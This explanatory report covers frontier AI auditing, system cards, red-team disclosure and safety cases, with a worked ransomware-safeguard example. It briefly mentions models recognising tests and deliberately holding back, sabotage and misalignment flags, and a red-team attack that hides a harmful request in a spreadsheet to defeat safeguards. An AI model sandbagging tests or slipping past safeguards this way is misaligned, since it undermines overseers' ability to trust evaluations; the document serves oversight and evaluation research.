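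Each increase in access also improves the tests. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor who can read it may notice when a model recognises a test or deliberately holds back. Output probabilities make it easier to forecast rare failures with Jones and colleagues' method, because an auditor who sees only the outputs would have to estimate the chance of a harmful answer by repeating each prompt many times.

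In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only black-box access, often for a few days or weeks. They rarely, if ever, saw training data or the inside of a model. Some evaluators have since obtained more access. In November, for example, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

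### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes how audits of the leading developers should work. It defines an audit as checking a company against outside standards as well as its own claims, because a company could otherwise pass by claiming very little. The proposal covers only companies that keep their model weights private, because models with public weights raise different problems.

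Nearly 50 people contributed to the paper. Some work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might gain from more auditing, so the paper is best read as a case for auditing made by people who are informed about it but also have a stake in it.

They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- Misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with making weapons.
- Unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent permanently deleting critical files.
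- Failures of information security, such as the theft of weights or user data.
- Harms that grow out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or didn't cause very significant harm. That is some evidence that the list fits present problems, but past incidents can't show whether it covers harms that have yet to occur. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

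The proposal is most distinctive in insisting that audits cover the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when a sound finding about one part leads people to a wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might examine a company's safest model and miss a riskier one, or test a configuration that the company later changes. Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation, yet help an attacker who splits the task into harmless-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. The error can also overstate risk, since strong controls may keep the risk from a dangerous model low.

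Auditors would examine a company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for its computing power may be training or running a model the auditors don't know about.

Each finding would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and would lapse or be downgraded if one of them changed materially. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that can change daily. Certificates in aviation and information security already depend on similar conditions.

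The hard part is defining a material change. If every adjustment to a filter counts, auditors will have to re-examine the company constantly, but if too few changes count, people will rely on findings about a system that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues say the field has not yet agreed on which changes should count.

### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit can't justify as much confidence as a year-long one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers can tell how much an auditor checked and how much they took on trust. A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

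| Level, duration and cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Outputs and written reasoning from several versions of one system, some documents, a few interviews | Most of what the company says, including about its training and other systems | Testing found no glaring faults in this system |
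| AAL-2, moderate: months, $1 million or more | Grey-box access to the main systems, samples of logs and training data, incident records, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules |
| AAL-3, high: several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, records of computing use, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size |
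| AAL-4, very high: continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has an evasion method or code-breaking technique unknown to the designers | The company is keeping to its commitments even if it is trying hard to cheat |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ most in where the evidence comes from. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but gathers most of the evidence directly, by repeating some internal tests and checking that the model under audit is the one on sale. The auditor also checks most or all of the safety case, the company's structured argument that the system is safe enough. An AAL-2 audit should catch carelessness and selective reporting, but a company could still conceal an entire model.

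In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice because they knew of only a few recent assessments that reached it. One of the first was METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR could therefore judge evidence that the public couldn't see, and say whether Anthropic had good reason to withhold it. But Anthropic had chosen the question and written the argument under review. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such an engagement wouldn't count as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

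They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun letting evaluators work inside their companies, in some cases with the kind of access that AAL-2 requires.

Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would have to expose deliberate deception, which requires the auditor to know that nothing important is missing. Checking the records a company provides is much easier than proving that it has no others. A single employee could switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

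An auditor can partly solve this by accounting for computing power. The auditor works out how much computing the company's hardware could have done and subtracts the work in its verified records. The remainder is the most computing that any hidden training run could have used. Brundage and colleagues would add rewards for whistleblowers, who may know about things that aren't in any log.

A second difficulty, long familiar to arms inspectors, is that auditors often need the information the other side most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, may eventually help by letting a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about it, but they still require too much computation for practical use at scale. Another method runs tests inside sealed hardware, so that the company can't see the auditor's questions and the auditor can't copy the model.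 AISI and Anthropic have tried this with the software PySyft, though only on small models outside commercial use.

The auditor would also have to keep monitoring the system, because a verified system can change within minutes. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they marked both dates as uncertain. They intended AAL-4 for uses as demanding as checking compliance with an AI agreement between the United States and China.

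All four levels are still only a design. It seems likely that an AAL-2 team would catch faults that an AAL-1 team misses, but no experiment has shown this. The claim that AAL-3 would expose most concealment is more doubtful. Financial auditors have had well over a century of practice and wide access to company records, yet according to Brundage and colleagues, they have done poorly at detecting deliberate fraud.

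### Keeping auditors independent

Before it collapsed in an accounting scandal, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues use the case to show how a large client can compromise an auditor. They say fees should never depend on the findings, and auditors should not sell consulting to companies they audit or rely on one client for much of their income. Other professions often consider this reliance dangerous once one client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor might be unable to stay below that share.

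Large consultancies have many other clients, but they may also do other business with the company they assess. Anthropic engaged Accenture as an evaluator in September 2026, while Accenture was working with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. The two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

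Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay for audits instead of the audited company. Insurers have a financial interest in accurate findings, but they may not cover the most uncertain risks of developing frontier models, and their auditors would then have less reason to look for those risks. A fund or levy would need someone to collect the money and choose the auditors. There is little evidence on which arrangement works best, although researchers have tested one alternative with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

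An auditor can still depend on AI companies even if they don't pay it. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Standard contracts would make this harder, because auditors couldn't compete by asking for less access. Brundage and colleagues also want an oversight body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US public companies. The new body would accredit AI auditors, check their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

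Such a body would probably need legislation, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink an already small profession. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist AI safety evaluators had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. Many experts also own shares in the developers or have recently worked for them. As a compromise, the paper would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit but let other specialists take part if they disclose theirs. Oversight also doesn't guarantee good audits. The accounting board's inspectors keep finding auditors who complete their checklists but miss larger problems.

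Confidentiality terms can hide the conditions under which an evaluator worked. Several evaluators now follow AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. In line with it, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, and that it received four. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The disclosure gives readers reason to put less weight on the result, but it didn't get SecureBio more time.

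Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms because they "have all the bargaining power". He proposes a law that requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. Three US states have laid the groundwork for audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A legal minimum would strengthen evaluators' position, but a badly written one could become a routine that companies learn to satisfy.

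Control over publication matters just as much, because a developer with a veto can block an unfavorable report. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, under an agreement with METR later that year, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

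Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits generally. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Readers would still have to trust the auditor about evidence they couldn't see, and someone would have to settle disputes over redactions. Companies might also share less with an auditor whose report they can't block, a worry about candour that Wood and Duggan raised about red teams.

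### The developers' objections

Developers accept outside assessment in principle but want to limit when and how it happens. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), says such assessment may help confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts". The main objections concern trade secrets, security and delay.

An auditor who works for several rivals could carry knowledge from one to another, even unintentionally. Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as commercially sensitive, and it withholds its models' architecture even from the METR team that has much of an employee's access, according to Infobae. But Brundage and colleagues say that companies already show their secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers. In mergers, a "clean team" studies the confidential material and takes no part in decisions where it could be misused. AI auditors could likewise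 work on company premises or monitored laptops, divide the most sensitive material among themselves, and face penalties for leaks.

These measures answer much of the objection, but withholding information still limits an audit. White-box access, as Brundage and colleagues define it, includes the architecture, so an auditor who isn't given the architecture can't offer the assurance that depends on white-box access, however many other documents the company shares.

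The security objection is harder to answer, because everyone with access to a model's weights is another possible route for theft. A detailed report could also teach attackers how to get past the safeguards. Auditors can reduce the risk of theft by testing the model inside the company's own systems without taking a copy, and they can reduce the risk of helping attackers by leaving the details out of the public report. Brundage and colleagues also argue that if safety information is too dangerous to publish, the public needs someone independent to check the company's claims on its behalf.

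Delay can hurt an AI developer, because a few weeks can decide who releases a new capability first. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The 20 business days in AEF-1 amount to four weeks, and an AAL-2 audit takes months.

Much of that work need not delay a release, because an auditor can examine a company's governance and security between launches and then concentrate on what has changed. Tests of the new model still have to wait until it is nearly finished. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always impose some burden, and that careful companies could fall behind if their rivals skip them. They see this as a reason to audit every frontier developer, which would spread the delay more evenly but require far more auditors than the field now has.

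## What can a model card tell its reader?

A model card can report what a developer tested, found and concluded. All the evidence for this comes from the tests, audits and records behind the card, some of which readers rarely see. Most people who want to judge a model have to rely largely on the card, because they can't read the red team's logs and an auditor may be allowed to publish only a summary.

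### What a 2026 system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, opens with an executive summary. The first part covers risks that Anthropic tracks under its safety policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It then covers hacking, harmful requests, users' wellbeing, political bias, and how the model behaves as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's cards cover many of the same topics, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also has sections on training data, threat models and the company's internal use of its models, and a log of changes.

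The Opus 5.5 summary mixes test results, judgements and promises, which readers have to check in different ways.

| Kind of statement | Examples from the Opus 5.5 summary | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | In long conversations, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations | The prompts, the counts and the scoring rule, or a chance to repeat the test |
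| Judgement | The model has capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2); the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low" | The definition of each threshold and the reasoning that leads from the tests to the verdict |
| Promise | Anthropic will keep a wider safety margin against jailbreaks for now, while it works on reducing false alarms | A deadline, a measure of success and someone to look again later |

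Some statements are harder to classify. Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". This is a null result, though it sounds like a verdict on the safeguards. Its value depends on how hard the testers looked and how likely they were to find such a jailbreak if one existed. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 matches or beats two earlier models on every cyber test "we report in this system card". That wording properly limits the claim to the reported tests, but readers would need access to the company's records to find out whether there were others.

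Many of the statements are comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic rules out CB-2 for Opus 5.5 because it differs only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still has several of the weaknesses that ruled out CB-2 for that model. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, the mistake would carry over to Opus 5.5. Comparisons are good for noticing that a model has become worse, but two models can score alike and both be unsafe.

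A careful card also states the configuration used to produce each result. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's agent tests, but Anthropic ran those tests without the product's extra safeguards. A reader who misses that detail will think the product is less well protected than it is. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Both choices are reasonable, but the safety results are weak evidence of how the model responds to harmful requests when it reasons for longer.

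### The missing number in the Claude 2 card

A model card can give exact figures and still leave out the one a reader needs. Kaur gives an example from the card for Claude 2, which Anthropic published in July 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts it had held back for testing. For four of them, the scorer rated the model's response as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2%, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

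But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't say how many were harmful. If, for example, Anthropic flagged a prompt when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four flagged prompts could account for anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. At those rates, a million requests of the same kind would produce between about 2,400 and 12,200 harmful responses.

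Kaur considers the rate per response more relevant to deployment, because responses are what users receive. The rate per prompt matters too, since an attacker who gets a refusal can ask again. A card could easily give both rates.

Readers would also need to know how similar the five responses to a prompt tend to be. The Claude 2 card mentions one flagged prompt for which about half of the responses went wrong, so harmful responses seem to cluster on particular prompts. If the correlation within a prompt were 0.5, to take another illustrative figure, 1,640 responses would provide only about as much information as 550 independent ones, and an interval calculated without accounting for this would be too narrow.

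The Claude 2 card still reported more than most. Kaur reviewed nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025, and found only one yes-or-no harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the nine reported how far the results depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary and leaves the full audit to separate work. The review also predates the 2026 cards, so it may not describe current practice.

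### From the test to the page

Rounding can remove as much information as leaving a number out. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a simulation with "more than 54,000" tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. That wording would fit four flags for Sol and two for Astra, a difference that could easily be chance, as well as 2,000 and 1,000, which would be strong evidence of an improvement.

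Words such as "low" are similarly hard to interpret. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 referred to a "very low" rating for another model, Fable 5, and reported no new concerns about Opus 5. In September, the summary for Opus 5.5 put the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". The risk may have risen, or Anthropic may have been rating something broader than a single model. The September summary doesn't give the argument for its rating, but refers readers to a separate Risk Report from August.

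Omissions are the hardest to interpret because readers can't tell whether a thin card means that the developer ran few tests or published few of them. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards at length, called OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops", and doubted that the tests in it would reveal a new alignment problem.

Few people read all of a long model card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, skips material that looks as expected, though the card has to include it in case something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to review a card for a general audience, but an unwelcome result can go unnoticed in the parts that reviewers skip.

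Developers also correct cards after publication. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health-related answers, because it had set up the earlier evaluation wrongly. In a revised card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained that it had removed leaks from a set of test problems and rerun them, and that 8 of the 11 earlier successes were still correct. Both companies disclosed their corrections, but anyone who quotes a card should still give the date of the version they used.

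### Good documents and strong evidence

A well-written card can rest on weak evidence, and a badly written one can conceal strong evidence. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, therefore rates the two separately. For any safety claim in a public document, readers should be able to identify:

- what the claim is about;
- where it applies;
- the threat model;
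- the threshold or standard;
- the evidence;
- the decision that follows from it.

Samadi then scores the document from 0 to 4 in each of eight categories. Safeguards and remaining risk carry the most weight, at 18 points out of 100, because Samadi thinks many public claims fail there. A developer may describe a threat and a threshold clearly, then list its safeguards without showing how much they reduce the risk.

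Confidence in the evidence is labelled separately. It is high if the methods are public and outsiders have seriously challenged or repeated the work, medium if readers can inspect the methods but the main evidence is internal, and low if the claim depends mostly on redacted, unspecified or future evidence.

Anthropic's decision on CB-2 shows why it is useful to separate understanding a decision from checking the tests behind it. The summary names the threshold, gives a reason for thinking Opus 5.5 falls short of it, and states the consequence, which is that the model gets the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5. A reader can follow this explanation without being able to check the tests, so its clarity alone is not a reason to trust the decision.

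Samadi's worked example is a promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for each major deployment. Samadi gives this 3 out of 4 for scope, because OpenAI partly decides for itself which deployments are major, and 2 out of 4 for capability evidence, because the promise doesn't include any results.

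Samadi acknowledges that the category weights are approximate, and another reader might choose different ones. The total score also matters less than the questions, which anyone can use to assess a single paragraph of a card.

### What evaluation reports leave out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how much evaluators disclose about the conditions in which they worked. The paper uses "audit" for any formal evaluation of a model, including a developer's own, so many of its examples are not external audits in the sense used here. After reviewing 25 earlier papers and interviewing 10 experts, the researchers designed a template called an audit card, which could stand alone or form part of a system card.

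Three principles apply throughout the template. Evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limitations of their work. They should also report six features:

- **Who:** the evaluators' expertise and background.
- **What:** the version and components under test, the threat model, and the changes that would make the result obsolete.
- **How:** the method, and how to interpret the scores.
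- **Access and resources:** what the evaluators could see, and how much time, money and computing power they had.
- **Integrity:** who chose and paid the evaluators, their conflicts of interest, and any contract terms that restrict what they may publish.
- **Review and communication:** who checked the work, and how readers can ask for corrections.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier models, dated from October 2023 to February 2025. On each principle or feature, a report got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The mean score was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and worst on access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15).

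None of the 20 reports scored 2 for access or integrity. Only seven gave any information about access and resources, and only three about integrity. Those three mostly described the contracts of people whose performance served as a baseline for the model, not the evaluators' contracts. No report stated what would make its results obsolete. All seven reports from AISI, METR and Apollo Research scored 0 for integrity, so the gaps weren't confined to developers. One interviewee suggested that evaluators run out of time, or assume that the technical details are enough to show the quality of their work.

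Practice also varied within a single company. Google DeepMind's four documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, the highest in the survey.

The scores measure how much a report disclosed, so a low score doesn't mean the evaluation was poor. An evaluator who stated that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for review. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a three-point scale loses a lot of detail.

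The newest report in the survey is from February 2025, and some practices have changed since. For example, SecureBio disclosed that it got four business days with GPT-6 Astra instead of five. Most of the 20 reports lacked this kind of information. Evaluators who follow AEF-1 would probably score better on access and integrity today, but that doesn't show how common such disclosure has become.

For the more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and the other six companies between D+ and D−. These top three companies each received only a C+ for risk assessment. They were apparently better at sharing information than at assessing risks,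 which is another reason to judge documents and evidence separately.

The index can't show whether cards have become more complete, though. The information-sharing grade draws on ten indicators, including a company's stance on regulation, its response to the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company's grade could rise or fall without any change to its system cards.

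### What a card should include

Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields for red-team null results, with a separate copy for each model and category of harm. The template is strongest on numbers and the audit card on working conditions. This table combines the most important fields from both and adds the scoring rule.

| Needed for | What the card should state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
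| Both | Model version, safeguards, tools and settings | Readers apply the result to a different configuration |
| Both | Threat model and category of harm | A result about one danger reassures people about another |
| Both | Changes that would make the result obsolete | People rely on it after the system has changed |
| Red-team result | What counts as one trial, the number of independent trials, and the number of responses per prompt | One long campaign looks like hundreds of tests |
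| Red-team result | Exact number of failures, in the same unit as the trials | Readers can't calculate a rate |
| Red-team result | Correlation between results, or an upper limit on it | The result looks more precise than it is |
| Red-team result | Scoring rule and its known error rates | Readers can't tell harmful responses from scoring mistakes |
| Red-team result | How often the procedure succeeds on a positive control and on an acceptable model | A null result has no known weight |
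| Audit | Auditors' expertise, selection, payment and conflicts of interest | Readers can't judge competence or independence |
| Audit | Access level, time and other resources | A brief look passes for a thorough one |
| Audit | Limits on publication, and who reviewed the findings | Readers take silence for a clean result |
| Both | The claim that the evidence supports, and the decision that followed | Readers draw a broader conclusion than the evidence allows |

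Kaur's template omits the scoring rule, which is surprising because Kaur's own analysis treats the harm rate as a product of that rule. Wan and colleagues found that different scoring programs can produce failure rates that differ by a factor of four for the same set of responses.

Kaur also wants developers to decide before a test how small a difference it should be able to detect, so that they can't choose a convenient figure afterwards. For very rare harms, developers use the last field in the template to state whether any affordable test could find them. If probably not, they should state that null results can't establish safety in that category and name the other evidence they rely on.

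According to Kaur, developers already have all the data they need for the template when they run the test. That is plausible for counts and settings, but less so for the procedure's success rate on an acceptable model, which Kaur elsewhere calls hard to estimate. The honest entry for some fields will be "unknown", which would still be more useful to a reader than a blank.

Filling in the template also takes time, which evaluators with only a few days to test a model may prefer to spend on testing. Staufer and colleagues recognise this, and their interviewees said that policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and read them only for the main points. A short summary with the full table in an appendix would suit both policymakers and readers who want the detail. A template can't guarantee that the entries are true, so an auditor still has to check them.

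### How much should developers publish?

The main argument for fuller disclosure is that developers benefit from favourable results and choose which ones to publish. Without exact counts and working conditions, outsiders have to trust the developer. Detailed reports also help other evaluators. Staufer and colleagues' interviewees thought evaluators currently use the reports more than policymakers do, because the details help them reproduce results and get better at elicitation.

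As with audits, developers worry about revealing trade secrets and giving attackers a working jailbreak. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because the questions and answers may end up in the training data of later models or in the search results of a model that can browse the web. Kaur therefore proposes that independent bodies keep some test sets under controlled access.

Most of the fields in the table reveal none of this. Knowing that five experts each spent 40 hours on a model and found two universal jailbreaks does not tell an attacker how either jailbreak works. Knowing the auditor's fee would probably not help an attacker either. Evaluators who work on weapons may not want to be named, but Staufer and colleagues suggest that a report could describe their backgrounds anonymously and as a group.

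Results for particular kinds of harm are more sensitive. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 got worse at handling requests about surveillance and influence operations. This was useful to regulators and customers, but it also gave attackers a hint about where to start. A developer could delay publishing such a result until it has fixed the fault, as software companies often do with security holes. The delay would need a limit, or a developer could postpone bad news indefinitely.

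When a developer withholds something, it can at least disclose the omission in the card. Samadi gives partial credit for a redaction if the document explains what is missing and why, and leaves enough for readers to assess the claim. A result that the document never mentions gets little or no credit, even if the developer did the work. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may redact or summarise results to protect either safety or intellectual property. A card should specify which reason applies, so that readers can tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

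Readers can't tell whether a redaction is justified, so a reviewer with access to the redacted material has to judge for them, as METR did with Anthropic's sabotage report. If the reviewer thinks the developer has withheld too much, the card should include that objection next to the redaction.

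## How can the three be joined in one safety argument?

The most developed way to join red-team results, audit findings and a model card is to write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. The developer starts with one claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Red-team results and audit findings support different parts of the argument, and the developer uses the model card to tell the public what the argument covers.

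Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries from car-making to healthcare now use them too. Interest in safety cases for AI dates mostly from 2024, when AISI made them a research topic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to them in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, think AI researchers use the name but omit much of the method.

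### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has a main claim, sub-claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. A careful author also lists defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail.

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot that, without safeguards, could help people write ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay). The main claim of the safety argument could be that, in configuration C, the safeguards stop an unskilled user from getting serious help writing it.

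Each term in that claim needs a definition. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The developer could count anything above 0.5 as serious help. "Stop" also needs a limit, because one success in a million attempts would refute an absolute claim. So the developer claims only that the safeguards hold against a novice who spends up to 40 hours trying to get past them. This example and its figures are illustrative.

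The evidence might be a log showing that ten red-team testers failed to get serious help within 40 hours. Authors then have to explain why that failure is evidence about novices. For instance, the testers may have been more skilled than a novice, been offered a large bonus for success and attacked the configuration that customers will use. This step is easy to skip. Feakins and colleagues point to one published framework in which evidence alone supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Without an argument, a reader can't tell why a good score on existing tests would rule out new kinds of attack.

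One defeater in the ransomware example is that all ten testers might have written only in English. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for a safety case about a company's use of an AI agent. One is that two claims depend on the same test method, so they don't support the case independently. Another is that employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they keep using the agent.

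The researchers treat an open defeater as a sign that the case needs more evidence or argument, not as proof that it will fail. That makes sense for the problem with the test method, but they concede that no further evidence or argument could resolve the defeater about employees, so someone has to decide whether to accept it. Safety engineers call the risk that remains after precautions the residual risk, and expect a named "risk owner" to accept it or pay for more precautions.

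### Splitting up the claim

The ransomware claim depends on at least five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Who supplies it | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test requests cover the ways a novice would seek help | A list of requests based on how criminals work | Experts on cybercrime | Novices find a route that isn't on the list |
| The safeguards withstand 40 hours of attack | Attack logs, the scoring rule and a positive control | Red team | Someone posts a ready-made jailbreak online |
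| C is what customers are using | Configuration records and spot checks of the live product | External auditor | The developer changes a filter after the check |
| The developer has reported every test run | The full run log, computing records and interviews | External auditor | Staff ran some tests outside the logged system |
| The developer will repair new weaknesses in time | Monitoring, continued red-teaming and the record of past repairs | Developer, with checks by the auditor | An attack spreads faster than the repairs |

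The main claim fails if any one of them is false.

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could produce the red-team evidence. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each tester tries to get as many of them answered as possible. The developer plots the number of answers against the time each tester spent getting past the safeguards. When a tester would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds to their recorded time instead of banning the account, because bans would keep interrupting the work. A separate red team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

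The developer then has to show that 40 hours is long enough to matter. Clymer and colleagues do this with an "uplift model", which estimates how much risk the AI system adds. They calculate the expected harm per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates R for a world without the chatbot and for a world with the protected chatbot, and the difference is the uplift.

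Safeguards reduce p(t) by making the same answers take longer to get. Suppose a novice with an unprotected chatbot would have a 10% chance of success after 60 hours. If safeguards add 40 hours, the novice needs 100 hours to reach the same 10%. They would therefore keep someone who gives up after 80 hours below 10%, but not someone prepared to work for 200 hours.

The choice of 40 hours therefore depends on how patient attackers are, which the model takes from experts' estimates. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but warn that very cautious assumptions could produce false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily. They also say this kind of case is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, because there is little time to notice and respond.

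Their published argument relies mostly on the developer's own policy as evidence that the safeguards will stay in place. Several other claims rest on "expert assessment", and the argument includes no claim that the developer has reported every test. Selective reporting could therefore go unnoticed unless an external auditor checked the run log.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, describe two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised trial, logs each time a doctor disagrees with it, and monitors changes in its performance. The other has only the accuracy figure. They argue that only the first hospital can defend a high-confidence decision to use the model, because confidence depends on the evidence available to the decision-maker. By the same reasoning, two developers with identical red-team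 results may deserve different degrees of trust if only one has let an auditor check the logs.

The developer would publish the claim, its limits and its expiry in the system card. For example, the claim might not cover experienced programmers or people who steal the model's weights. It could expire on a set date or after an event, such as the addition of a new tool or filter.

The developer must also show that it can repair new weaknesses in time. Clymer and colleagues test this by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable threshold, so a developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month has enough time. They stress that the one-month figure is arbitrary. A month would be far too long for a harm that an attacker could cause within days.

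### Following one finding

A safety case soon goes out of date unless someone tracks what testers find and what the developer does about it. Safety engineers use a hazard log to record the dangers they still have to reduce. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are well placed to do the same, since they already publish evaluations and system cards. The example record applies this idea to a single red-team finding.

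Suppose a tester hides a request in a spreadsheet on 3 March and gets usable ransomware code after six hours. She logs the finding as F-031, along with the configuration, the prompt, the response and the time taken. A colleague reads the response, confirms it provides serious help and repeats the attack.

Six hours is well short of 40, so the developer can no longer make the claim about C. The developer can't dismiss the result by arguing that a novice would have needed longer than a skilled tester, because the safety case relies on the testers' extra skill as a safety margin when they fail.

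Engineers then add a filter that reads spreadsheets. This creates a new configuration, C2, and the old results don't automatically apply to it, so new testers repeat the attack and try hiding the request in other kinds of file. They also rerun some earlier attacks in case the filter has weakened something else. None of the attacks works, so the developer closes F-031 for C2 on 20 March.

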